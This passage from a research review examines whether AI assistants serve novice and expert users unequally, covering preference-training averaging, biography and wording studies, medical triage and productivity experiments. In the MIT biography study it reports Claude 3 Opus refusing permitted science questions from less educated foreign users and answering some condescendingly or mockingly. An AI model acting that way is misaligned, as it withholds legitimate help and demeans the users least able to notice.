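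The researchers reweighted the data to balance the two groups, but this made almost no difference. They suggest that MATHia should track reading as a separate skill on the exercises that need it. This seems more promising, because a model with no way to represent reading will count an error caused by misreading as a mathematical mistake, however heavily the data is weighted towards the students who misread. The reading estimates are also imperfect. They rely partly on early mistakes and requests for hints, so some of the "weaker readers" may have been good readers who were struggling with the software.

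### What preference training averages

Language model developers also pool data from people who want different things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person will choose, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard reward model treats all the choices as if one person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

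*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a common variant of preference training ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, rather than by how much users like them on average. In the paper's example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Training favours medium summaries, although long and short ones would each give more satisfaction on average. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, but more data wouldn't reverse the ranking, because anonymous choices don't reveal enough about how strongly different people feel.

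Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average satisfaction this can cost. They assume that users choose by the Boltzmann model and that each answer's value to a user lies between 0 and 1. If each user makes one comparison, then even the best method can, in the worst case, fall short of the highest possible average by a factor of

(β / 2) × (exp(β) + 1) / (exp(β) − 1).

This is about 1.3 for β = 2 and 2.5 for β = 5. More reliable users make the problem worse because, as in Chan and colleagues' proof, people's errors show how much is at stake for them. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad for large β. It grows exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original, as it usually does.

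Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. It achieves the best possible worst case, but only for the average across users. If the 90% and the 10% in the help-level example had to choose between a bare answer and a full explanation, Nash learning would give everyone the full explanation.

Tests of reward models show large gaps in accuracy between common and rare preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models predicted users' choices on two datasets, where guessing would be right half the time.

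| Training method | First dataset: majority | First dataset: minority | Second dataset: majority | Second dataset: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| GPO (personalised) | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Extra weight for the minority | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

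On the second dataset, the ordinary reward model usually predicted the opposite of what minority users chose. Personalisation alone didn't reliably help, because a model that can adapt to each user may still learn mostly from common preferences.

Conflicting preferences can also make a shared model less accurate, even when no group outnumbers the others. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three equal groups of raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One shared reward model was right 56% of the time for the best-served group and about 40% for the other two, while separate models for each group were right 64% to 73% of the time. This is a small demonstration, with only 60 simulated raters and a very simple reward model.

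### Remedies for preference training

PAFO first trains a reward model on everyone, then trains a specialised copy for each minority group. It then trains a single model to reproduce how far the appropriate specialised copy rates one answer above another. This model takes the user's identity and past choices as input but not her group, so the developer needs group labels only during training. Simply giving the minority extra weight achieved most of the gain, though on the second dataset it lowered the majority's result by about two percentage points.

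*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that needs group labels during use as well, but that comes with a guarantee for every group the developer names, including overlapping ones. Training looks for a policy that no fixed mix of answers would clearly beat within any of those groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group could have been 28% more satisfied than it was under Nash learning, but only 8% more satisfied than under the new method. If one group is a tenth as common as another, the developer still has to sample about ten times as many users to give it an equally strong guarantee. Most assistants also have to estimate labels such as "novice", so users placed in the wrong group would get answers meant for that group.

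Some personalised models seem to be about equally accurate for common and rare preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a reward model that was right 65.3% of the time over all samples and 65.2% when every type of user counted equally, although some types were far more common than others. The model was still wrong about a third of the time by either measure.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because RLHF keeps the language model close to its starting version. According to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that version tends to have already overfitted to majority behaviour. The paper therefore sorts users into clusters and uses separate starting models for majority and minority users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that developers had not yet applied such methods to widely available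 models, so few people may have benefited from them.

These studies mostly concern differences in taste or values. When users differ in skill, the training data may not include answers that suit a novice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the answers in existing preference datasets are too alike for many training methods to learn how people differ. If both answers in a pair require expert knowledge, a novice's choice between them can't show that he needed a simpler one.

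## Whether chat assistants answer some users worse

If training favours the majority, a chat assistant may answer the same question worse for some people than for others. Researchers test this by asking the same question while varying either its wording or what the assistant is told about the user. The reply can change in register (how technical and formal its language is), in accuracy, or in whether it answers at all. A beginner who asks what a pivot table does may benefit from plainer words, but not from a wrong answer or a refusal.

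### The same questions with different biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. They presented the study at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in January 2026. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. The questions were 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Because the models only had to pick an option, writing more simply or formally for some users can't explain any difference in the scores. A reply that picked no option counted as a refusal and lowered the accuracy score.

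In one experiment, the two biographies in each pair differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
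| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

The biographies hardly affected GPT-4. With Claude, low education and being from Iran did far more harm together than separately. On SciQ, Claude scored as well for the educated Iranian user as for the educated American. Its score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian.

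Llama 3 shows a different pattern. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by 12 to 23 points, and the score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. This looks more like a small model answering less accurately when the prompt contains extra text than one that treats less educated people worse. Its TruthfulQA scores went up with the biographies.

Other biographies produced somewhat different results. In an experiment that varied both education and whether the user was a native English speaker, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers, and the largest drop was for users who were both. With biographies of six less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 scored 93% to 94% on SciQ, a small but significant drop. Claude scored about 92% for the American users, 80% for the Iranian users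 and 83% to 85% for the Chinese users. MIT News' *Study*, the university's summary, reports significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, but the paper's tables show no drop in several cases and gains in a few.

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.8% from educated foreigners, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2% and Llama 3 less than 2% in every case.

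Refusals may explain most of Claude's loss of accuracy. For the five less educated foreigners whose exact scores are in the paper, its accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, while refusals to such users rose by 7 points. This comparison is rough because the refusal figure also covers other biographies. Claude often told a less educated user that it couldn't answer confidently given their background, but answered the same question correctly for someone else. It refused to answer questions from less educated Iranian or Russian users on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks.

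The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. Some imitated broken English. The share was below 1% for educated users and for the other two models. If the 43.7% holds for less educated foreigners, about one in twenty of all their questions got such a refusal.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm their mistakes, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training may also teach a model to withhold an answer that might mislead someone. The study doesn't test either explanation, though the contrast between Claude and GPT-4 suggests the problem depends on how developers train a model.

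The models are also old. The versions of GPT-4 and Claude date from early 2024, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted their results that June. The later studies described here tried newer models with other stated identities but didn't repeat this test, so they don't show whether current models still give less educated foreigners worse answers. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer model families wrongly refused fewer requests than older ones, except for Google's Gemma. A stated identity still affected refusals, but less than the choice of model and task did.

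### Whether a biography can stand in for a user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend their design by pointing to ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about users and carries them into later chats, so something like a biography does accompany these users' questions. But a stored note probably wouldn't read like the biographies in the study. The researchers generated some of the biographies of less educated people by asking GPT-4 to write as someone "very uneducated", and language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. The researchers saw no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but all the human-written ones described doctoral students.

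Scores also vary widely with the exact text of a biography. Claude got 69% of SciQ questions right for one less educated Iranian and 80% for two others. Llama 3 scored 89% to 91% with the doctoral students' biographies, but 67% and 77% with the two educated users in the table. Each score rests on thousands of answers, so it measures one biography's effect precisely, but a handful of biographies is a small sample of the people they are supposed to represent.

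Stating an identity can also affect answers differently from writing in a way that suggests it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, while others put the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete about 630 of 2,200 sentences when the user said he was Black, but 116 when the instruction was in African American English.

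Most of the difference in Gemma's failures seems to come from leaving out the biography, since it also failed only 95 times with an instruction in standard English and no biography. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect slips past the model's safety filters, but only 2% of the failures were outright refusals on policy grounds. Nearly all were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Another reason for caution is that Holmov and colleagues' probes did badly on natural chats when trained on stated traits.

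The questions in the MIT study stayed in faultless English. A real user with limited English or little schooling would probably have worded them differently, and the assistant would have had to handle that wording too.

### The same symptoms in different words

Medical questions are a good way to test whether wording affects a model's answers, because the right advice depends on the symptoms, not the spelling. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, such as adding typos, inserting extra spaces and changing the tone. They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. The smaller Llama 3 then read every reply, including its own, and recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

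Language models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed when they altered the message than when they reran the original. The table shows these increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
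| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change. If patients were more often wrongly told to stay at home, other errors, such as sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, must have become rarer. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed this change, even though telling someone with a serious illness to stay at home is usually the worse mistake. Under most alterations, women were also more likely than men to be wrongly steered away from seeing a clinician.

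The researchers also altered over 1,300 case descriptions and had models diagnose them, in some tests through a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. The drop was similar for changes as different as adding typos and swapping the patient's gender, so part of it may come from something the altered cases shared, such as how the researchers processed them.

Typos and extra spaces are meant to represent people with limited English or little experience of computers, but they imitate these people's writing poorly. Someone writing in a second language might choose the wrong word for a pain or get a tense wrong, which could change the symptoms they seem to describe.

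Changing a message's tone could also change its medical content, since a more dramatic message may suggest worse pain. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by asking ten physicians to judge original and reworded cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the originals, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). On cases reworded in a colourful tone, agreement with the majority fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for another model, Qwen2.5.

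The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3, although it had been the least accurate on the originals. The physicians' scores barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' advice was stable. The models' losses are the stronger evidence that their advice depends too much on wording. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

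The two studies found changes in different directions. In the first, rewording led models to recommend less care. In the second, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The studies used different models and different standards for the right advice, so a patient who writes unusually can expect less reliable advice, but not advice that consistently recommends too much or too little care.

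### Replies that match the level of the prompt

In everyday use, people with different backgrounds ask different questions, which makes unequal answers harder to recognise. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate the years of education needed to understand the user's prompts and Claude's replies. The two estimates correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states.

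These correlations compare averages for whole countries or states, so they don't show how closely replies match individual users' prompts. Differences in what people ask for could produce much of the pattern. In the same data, prompts about software needed 13.8 years of education and so did the replies, while prompts about everyday personal tasks needed 9.1 years and their replies 9.4. If people in two countries asked only about these subjects, and software made up 60% of requests in one and 40% in the other, the average prompt would need 11.9 years in the first and 11.0 in the second, and the average reply 12.0 and 11.2. The averages would rise together even if Claude's replies didn't depend on how people word their requests. Claude also rated both sides of every conversation, which could make the two estimates more alike.

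Appel and colleagues write that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only to sophisticated prompts. The averages aren't enough to show this, though it may be true, since Fuentes and Mueller found a direction inside other models that affects the reading level of their answers. Their claim also contrasts with the Copilot conversations described earlier, where replies were usually above the user's level. The Copilot study rated expertise instead of years of education, and it covered a different assistant more than a year earlier.

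If Claude does match its replies to the wording of prompts, a beginner may get an explanation he can follow. He may also get a less complete answer than an expert would, one that leaves out a risk or an alternative because his question sounded simple. The estimate of years of education can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how hard a reply is to read, not whether it is correct or complete.

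The same data weakly suggest that plain prompts don't lead to failure. Claude judged that it had succeeded at about 70% of tasks whose prompts needed less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level. But plainer prompts tend to come with easier tasks, so we would expect a higher success rate for them anyway.

Simplifying the language of an answer while keeping its substance may be difficult. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The physicians also saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small, but the result suggests that users may be just as satisfied with a simpler and poorer answer.

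A better test would ask the same question in plain and in technical words, then score the facts in each reply separately from its reading level. If the reply to the beginner uses shorter sentences but includes the same warnings, the simpler wording has probably helped him. If it omits the warnings, he has received worse help.

### What users leave out

Even an assistant that treats all wording equally depends on the user to supply the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a patient in everyday life, then decided what kind of care the patient needed and named the medical conditions behind that decision. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

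When the researchers gave the chatbots the whole case directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

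On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. The users scored at least 60 points lower than the chatbots did alone. About 26 of those points were lost because the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost after it had mentioned one.

Missing information from users explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Users added symptoms later in seven of these but not in the other nine. The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended the Australian emergency number. Omissions by users therefore account for at most about 26 of the 60 points, unless the omissions also made the chatbots less clear about which condition was most likely.

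The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Users named an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of these were correct, barely better than choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this loss because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favors longer lists, and users named fewer conditions than the chatbots suggested.

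In terms of AI fluency, omitting symptoms is a failure of description, and choosing poorly among the possibilities is a failure of discernment. An assistant can help with both by asking about missing symptoms and making clear which possibility matters most. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

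Details a user includes can also mislead the assistant. The same paper cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this changed the recommendation significantly, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide margin of error). Unlike a typo, a relative's opinion might be evidence about how ill someone looks, but it can also be wrong.

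Simulated users wouldn't have revealed these problems. When Bean and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they struggled with different cases than real people did. The data are from August to October 2024, and newer chatbots may ask better questions. But the researchers point out that a more knowledgeable model could also just widen the gap between what it can do alone and what people achieve with it.

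These results are averages, so they don't show which users left out the most. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, which interviewed Swedish health workers, staff said that patients with weaker writing, language or digital skills gave the system less information. Some parents wrote only that their child had spots or a fever. One nurse said that when language was also a barrier, taking the patient's history could then last 20 minutes or more.

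## Whether skilled or unskilled users gain more

In several experiments, the people who did worst on their own gained most from AI assistance. In records of everyday use, though, skilled users tend to get better results, and in a large school trial the strongest students gained most. AI assistance might widen the gap between skilled and unskilled users if patients with weak writing skills tell a medical system less.

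### Experiments in which the gap narrowed

The best-known early evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually introduced a conversational assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. A 2023 version of the paper reported a 34% improvement for novices.

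The assistant may have passed on the habits of the best agents, who would then have had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes the earlier results as consistent with this explanation. It also gives evidence that AI can disrupt top performers' routines.

Agents who do the same job at the same company tend to have similar backgrounds. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited a more varied group of 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1,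 which already had the report. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without AI.

The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Zero is the average for less educated people who never had the assistant. "Less educated" means having completed less than half of a degree or diploma after secondary school.

| Group | Task without AI | Task with AI | Follow-up, no AI earlier | Follow-up, AI earlier |
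|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Less educated participants gained 0.41 standard deviations more from AI than more educated participants did, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. The cap on scores may hide part of the remaining gap, since 21% of the more educated participants with AI got full or nearly full marks, compared with 13% of the less educated. In the follow-up, the gap was a third smaller among people who had used AI earlier, but this difference could be due to chance.

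Much of the narrowing seems to come from letting the AI write the reply. Among people who used the assistant, 64% pasted in a whole AI text, and less educated people did so more often. Those who asked for help with an unusually large part of the task scored about the same whatever their education, between 1.84 and 1.90 for the less educated and between 1.90 and 2.02 for the rest. In the follow-up without AI, these heavy users averaged 0.73 if they had spent longer than usual on the task, but only 0.07 if they had spent less. (They chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may simply have been more motivated.)

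Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2026) also found that the gap between skilled and unskilled users narrowed. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised the chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone got fewer questions right than people did.

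The researchers estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The variance between people was 59% smaller when they worked with AI. Variance is an average of squared differences, so the typical difference between people fell by less, a little over a third.

The people who did best alone weren't always the best with AI. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean that either ability perfectly predicted the other. But the estimates of solo ability mostly rest on three questions per person, and among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Skill at working with AI therefore looks like a separate trait, though perhaps one more closely related to solo ability than the 0.34 correlation suggests.

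Part of this trait seems to be a sense of what the AI knows. Language models scored each person's prompts for signs of this awareness, such as supplying information the AI would lack. People with higher scores did better with AI but had no clear advantage when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt might get a better reply whether or not its writer had thought about what the AI knew. Either way, the skill resembles what Dakan and Feller call description.

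### A simple model of narrowing and widening

Suppose a user hands over a share s of a task to the AI. Her own work would score x, and the work she gets from the AI would score a. Then, roughly,

result = (1 − s) × x + s × a.

For two users who hand over the same share,

gap with AI = (1 − s) × gap in their own work + s × gap in what they get from the AI.

If skilled and unskilled users get equally good work from the AI, the gap between their results shrinks by the share of the task they hand over. On this reading, participants in Argentina handed over about three-quarters of the task. The gap widens only if users differ more in what they get from the AI than in what they can do alone.

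Under the formula, handing over work can also make the result worse, which happens when a is lower than x. This may have lowered the quality of the best support agents' work.

Riedl and Weidmann's estimates fit this model fairly well. An advantage in solo ability was worth 0.46 times as much with AI as without it, although the data are compatible with values from 0.24 to 0.77. Skill at working with AI helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right, while solo ability did not help more on those questions. A better AI could therefore make knowing the subject matter less and skill at working with AI matter more. But a weighted average can't fully explain the results, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself.

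### Skilled users in everyday records

In a March report, Anthropic (2026) compared newer users of Claude with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when the analysis also accounted for the model, type of use and country. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

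People may get better at using Claude with practice. Those who had used it longer worked back and forth with it more and gave it fewer one-off orders. But Anthropic points out that early adopters may have differed from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

A difference this large could arise solely because less successful users leave. Suppose half of all new users succeed 55% of the time and the other half 75%, for an average of 65%. If two-thirds of the first half give up within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users succeed 70% of the time, even though nobody has learned anything.

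Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software. Claude read each transcript and rated how much expertise the user showed in that task. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved her aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

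Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. The gap was smaller between people with software jobs, who reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and others, who did so in 26%.

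However, the measures of expertise and success overlap. Claude rated expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify, so someone who asks for tests looks more expert, and the tests also provide the evidence required for verified success. On a looser measure that doesn't require this evidence, novices achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users at intermediate level and above. The ratio between the groups' success rates is much smaller on this measure, but novices still failed completely more than twice as often.

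### The Sierra Leone trial

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Sierra Leone that measured how much students gained. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs.

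Mathematics test scores rose 0.26 standard deviations more in these classes than in the others. The benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student had started. If this relationship is linear, a student who began one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, while one who began one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. Students who began more than 1.3 standard deviations below average would have gained nothing.

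*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students' requests for solutions from the tutor fell from 25% of queries in the first week to 10% in the last, while queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% to 90%. These figures combine all the students, so they don't show whether the weaker ones changed how they used the tutor.

Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held back the students who started behind, and teachers also reported gaps in those skills. If poor reading was the obstacle, an assistant that estimated only a student's mathematical skill would have missed it, much as the MATHia tutor did. Pairing students may also have mattered, because the stronger partner could have done most of the typing.

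*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another study of learning, in which participants with very low prior knowledge seemed to benefit no more from a language model than from ordinary study materials.

### Failures that users don't mention

Records of everyday use can also mislead because users often don't say when an answer was wrong. An invisible failure is a conversation that appears to end well although the user did not get what they needed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

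They sort these failures into types. In the "confidence trap", the user accepts a false statement because the AI presents it as certain. In the "walkaway", she stops replying. In the "silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but its reply is plausible enough that she doesn't object. This last type matters most for goal inference because the AI gets no evidence that it guessed the goal wrong.

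Potts and Sudhof also had three recent models answer the same users. Failures became much rarer, but the great majority were still invisible.

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof examined how these failures vary with it. They sampled 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a language model rate the user's fluency in each one on a four-level scale. For the main results, they removed two large batches of near-identical conversations, which left 20,969. The last three rows of the table combine their failure rates with the share of failures of each kind.

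| Share of conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| With any failure | 24% | 64% |
| With only invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
| With only visible failure | 3% | 38% |
| With both | under 1% | 12% |

The most fluent users had far more failures, but they usually pointed them out. They also attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. After allowing for complexity, length and topic, Potts and Sudhof found that fluent users were more likely to succeed.

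Adjusting for conversation length probably makes fluent users look more successful than they are. When fluent users get a bad answer, they tend to stay and correct it, which makes the conversation longer. Their short conversations are therefore mostly ones that went well, while less fluent users' short conversations include many that they abandoned.

Another problem is that language models labelled both fluency and failure from the same transcripts. A user who objects to a wrong answer is rated more fluent and also makes the failure easier to spot, so the two labels would be correlated even if fluency had no effect on the AI's answers. A labelling model may also miss a failure that nobody mentions, in which case the true failure rate for the least fluent users is above 24%. Each fluency rating also covers only one conversation, so an expert who asks a quick question can look like a beginner.

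Even so, the figures show that counting complaints could badly mislead a developer. She would find complaints in under 4% of the least fluent users' conversations and in about half of the most fluent users'. She might then conclude that the assistant serves the least fluent users best, and work on the problems of people who already know how to correct it.

### Finished work that its author can't check

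Ma and colleagues observed the same thing in person. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while using an AI agent for 30 minutes on a task from a data-science hiring test. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code and text.

The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a stand-in measure. When the researchers gave the AI the whole task in one prompt, it built this measure from the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model appears very accurate but is useless for predicting who will leave.

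Novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete than experts'. But on a test of how well people understood their own model, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Across both groups, people who left more to the AI finished more and understood less. For example, one designer who sent only two prompts met every completeness requirement but scored zero for understanding, while an expert data scientist understood everything but completed an eighth of the notebook.

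Expertise did little to prevent the hidden error, which was building a circular model. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 made this error, including four of the six experts in that group, and none of the 11 noticed. Three of the eight experts overall scored zero for understanding, and the low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the AI.

Novices may also have misjudged their own involvement. Seven of the 12 had said they usually keep more control than they did in this session, and none had said they keep less, though they were describing their ordinary work, where they might really be more involved. A setting where users choose how closely to supervise an assistant could therefore be a poor guide to how closely they actually supervise it.

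With 20 people and one task, these results can only suggest what to look for. Nobody did the main task without AI, so the study doesn't show who gained more. A novice who produces a complete notebook may have gained a great deal, or she may have a worthless model and be unable to tell.

### Gains, levels and learning

The studies compare different kinds of skill and measure different outcomes.

| Study | How it ranks users | Comparison without AI | Result |
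|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Skill and experience in the job | Yes, gradual rollout | Less skilled gained more |
| Cruces and colleagues | Education | Yes, random | Less educated gained more |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Score when working alone | Yes, same people | Less able gained more |
| Google | Earlier mathematics score | Yes, random | Stronger students gained more |
| Anthropic, March | Time since signing up | No | Longer-standing users succeeded more |
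| Anthropic, June | Expertise shown in transcript | No | Experts succeeded more |
| Potts and Sudhof | Fluency shown in transcript | No | Fluent users had more failures, but on harder tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | Reported data-science skill | No | Novices finished more, experts understood more |

Some of the conflict arises because some studies measure how much users gain from AI, while others measure only how well they perform with it. None of the last four studies shows how users would have done without AI, so none contradicts the finding that unskilled users gain more. In the Argentine experiment, the gap between more and less educated participants was three-quarters smaller with AI, but the more educated still scored slightly higher. A researcher who had seen only the records of people using the assistant would have reported that education helps people succeed with AI, and would have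 missed that the gap had shrunk.

The Sierra Leone trial is a real exception, because it measured gains and the stronger students gained more. But it measured how much mathematics students had learned, whereas the experiments in which the gap narrowed mostly scored work that people did with the AI's help. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76%, so in the formula's terms, students handed over very little of the work. Students who lacked the basics, or couldn't easily read the questions, may have had trouble using such help.

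The follow-up in Argentina supports this distinction. Access to the assistant narrowed the gap between the education groups by three-quarters during the task, but by only about a third once the assistant was gone. The follow-up came immediately and asked about the same task, so it provides little evidence about lasting skills. Customer support may be a counterexample, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that agents learned from their assistant. But these agents used it on the job for much longer than 20 minutes, and mostly needed to learn practices that the assistant could show them directly.

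### Tasks that need direction

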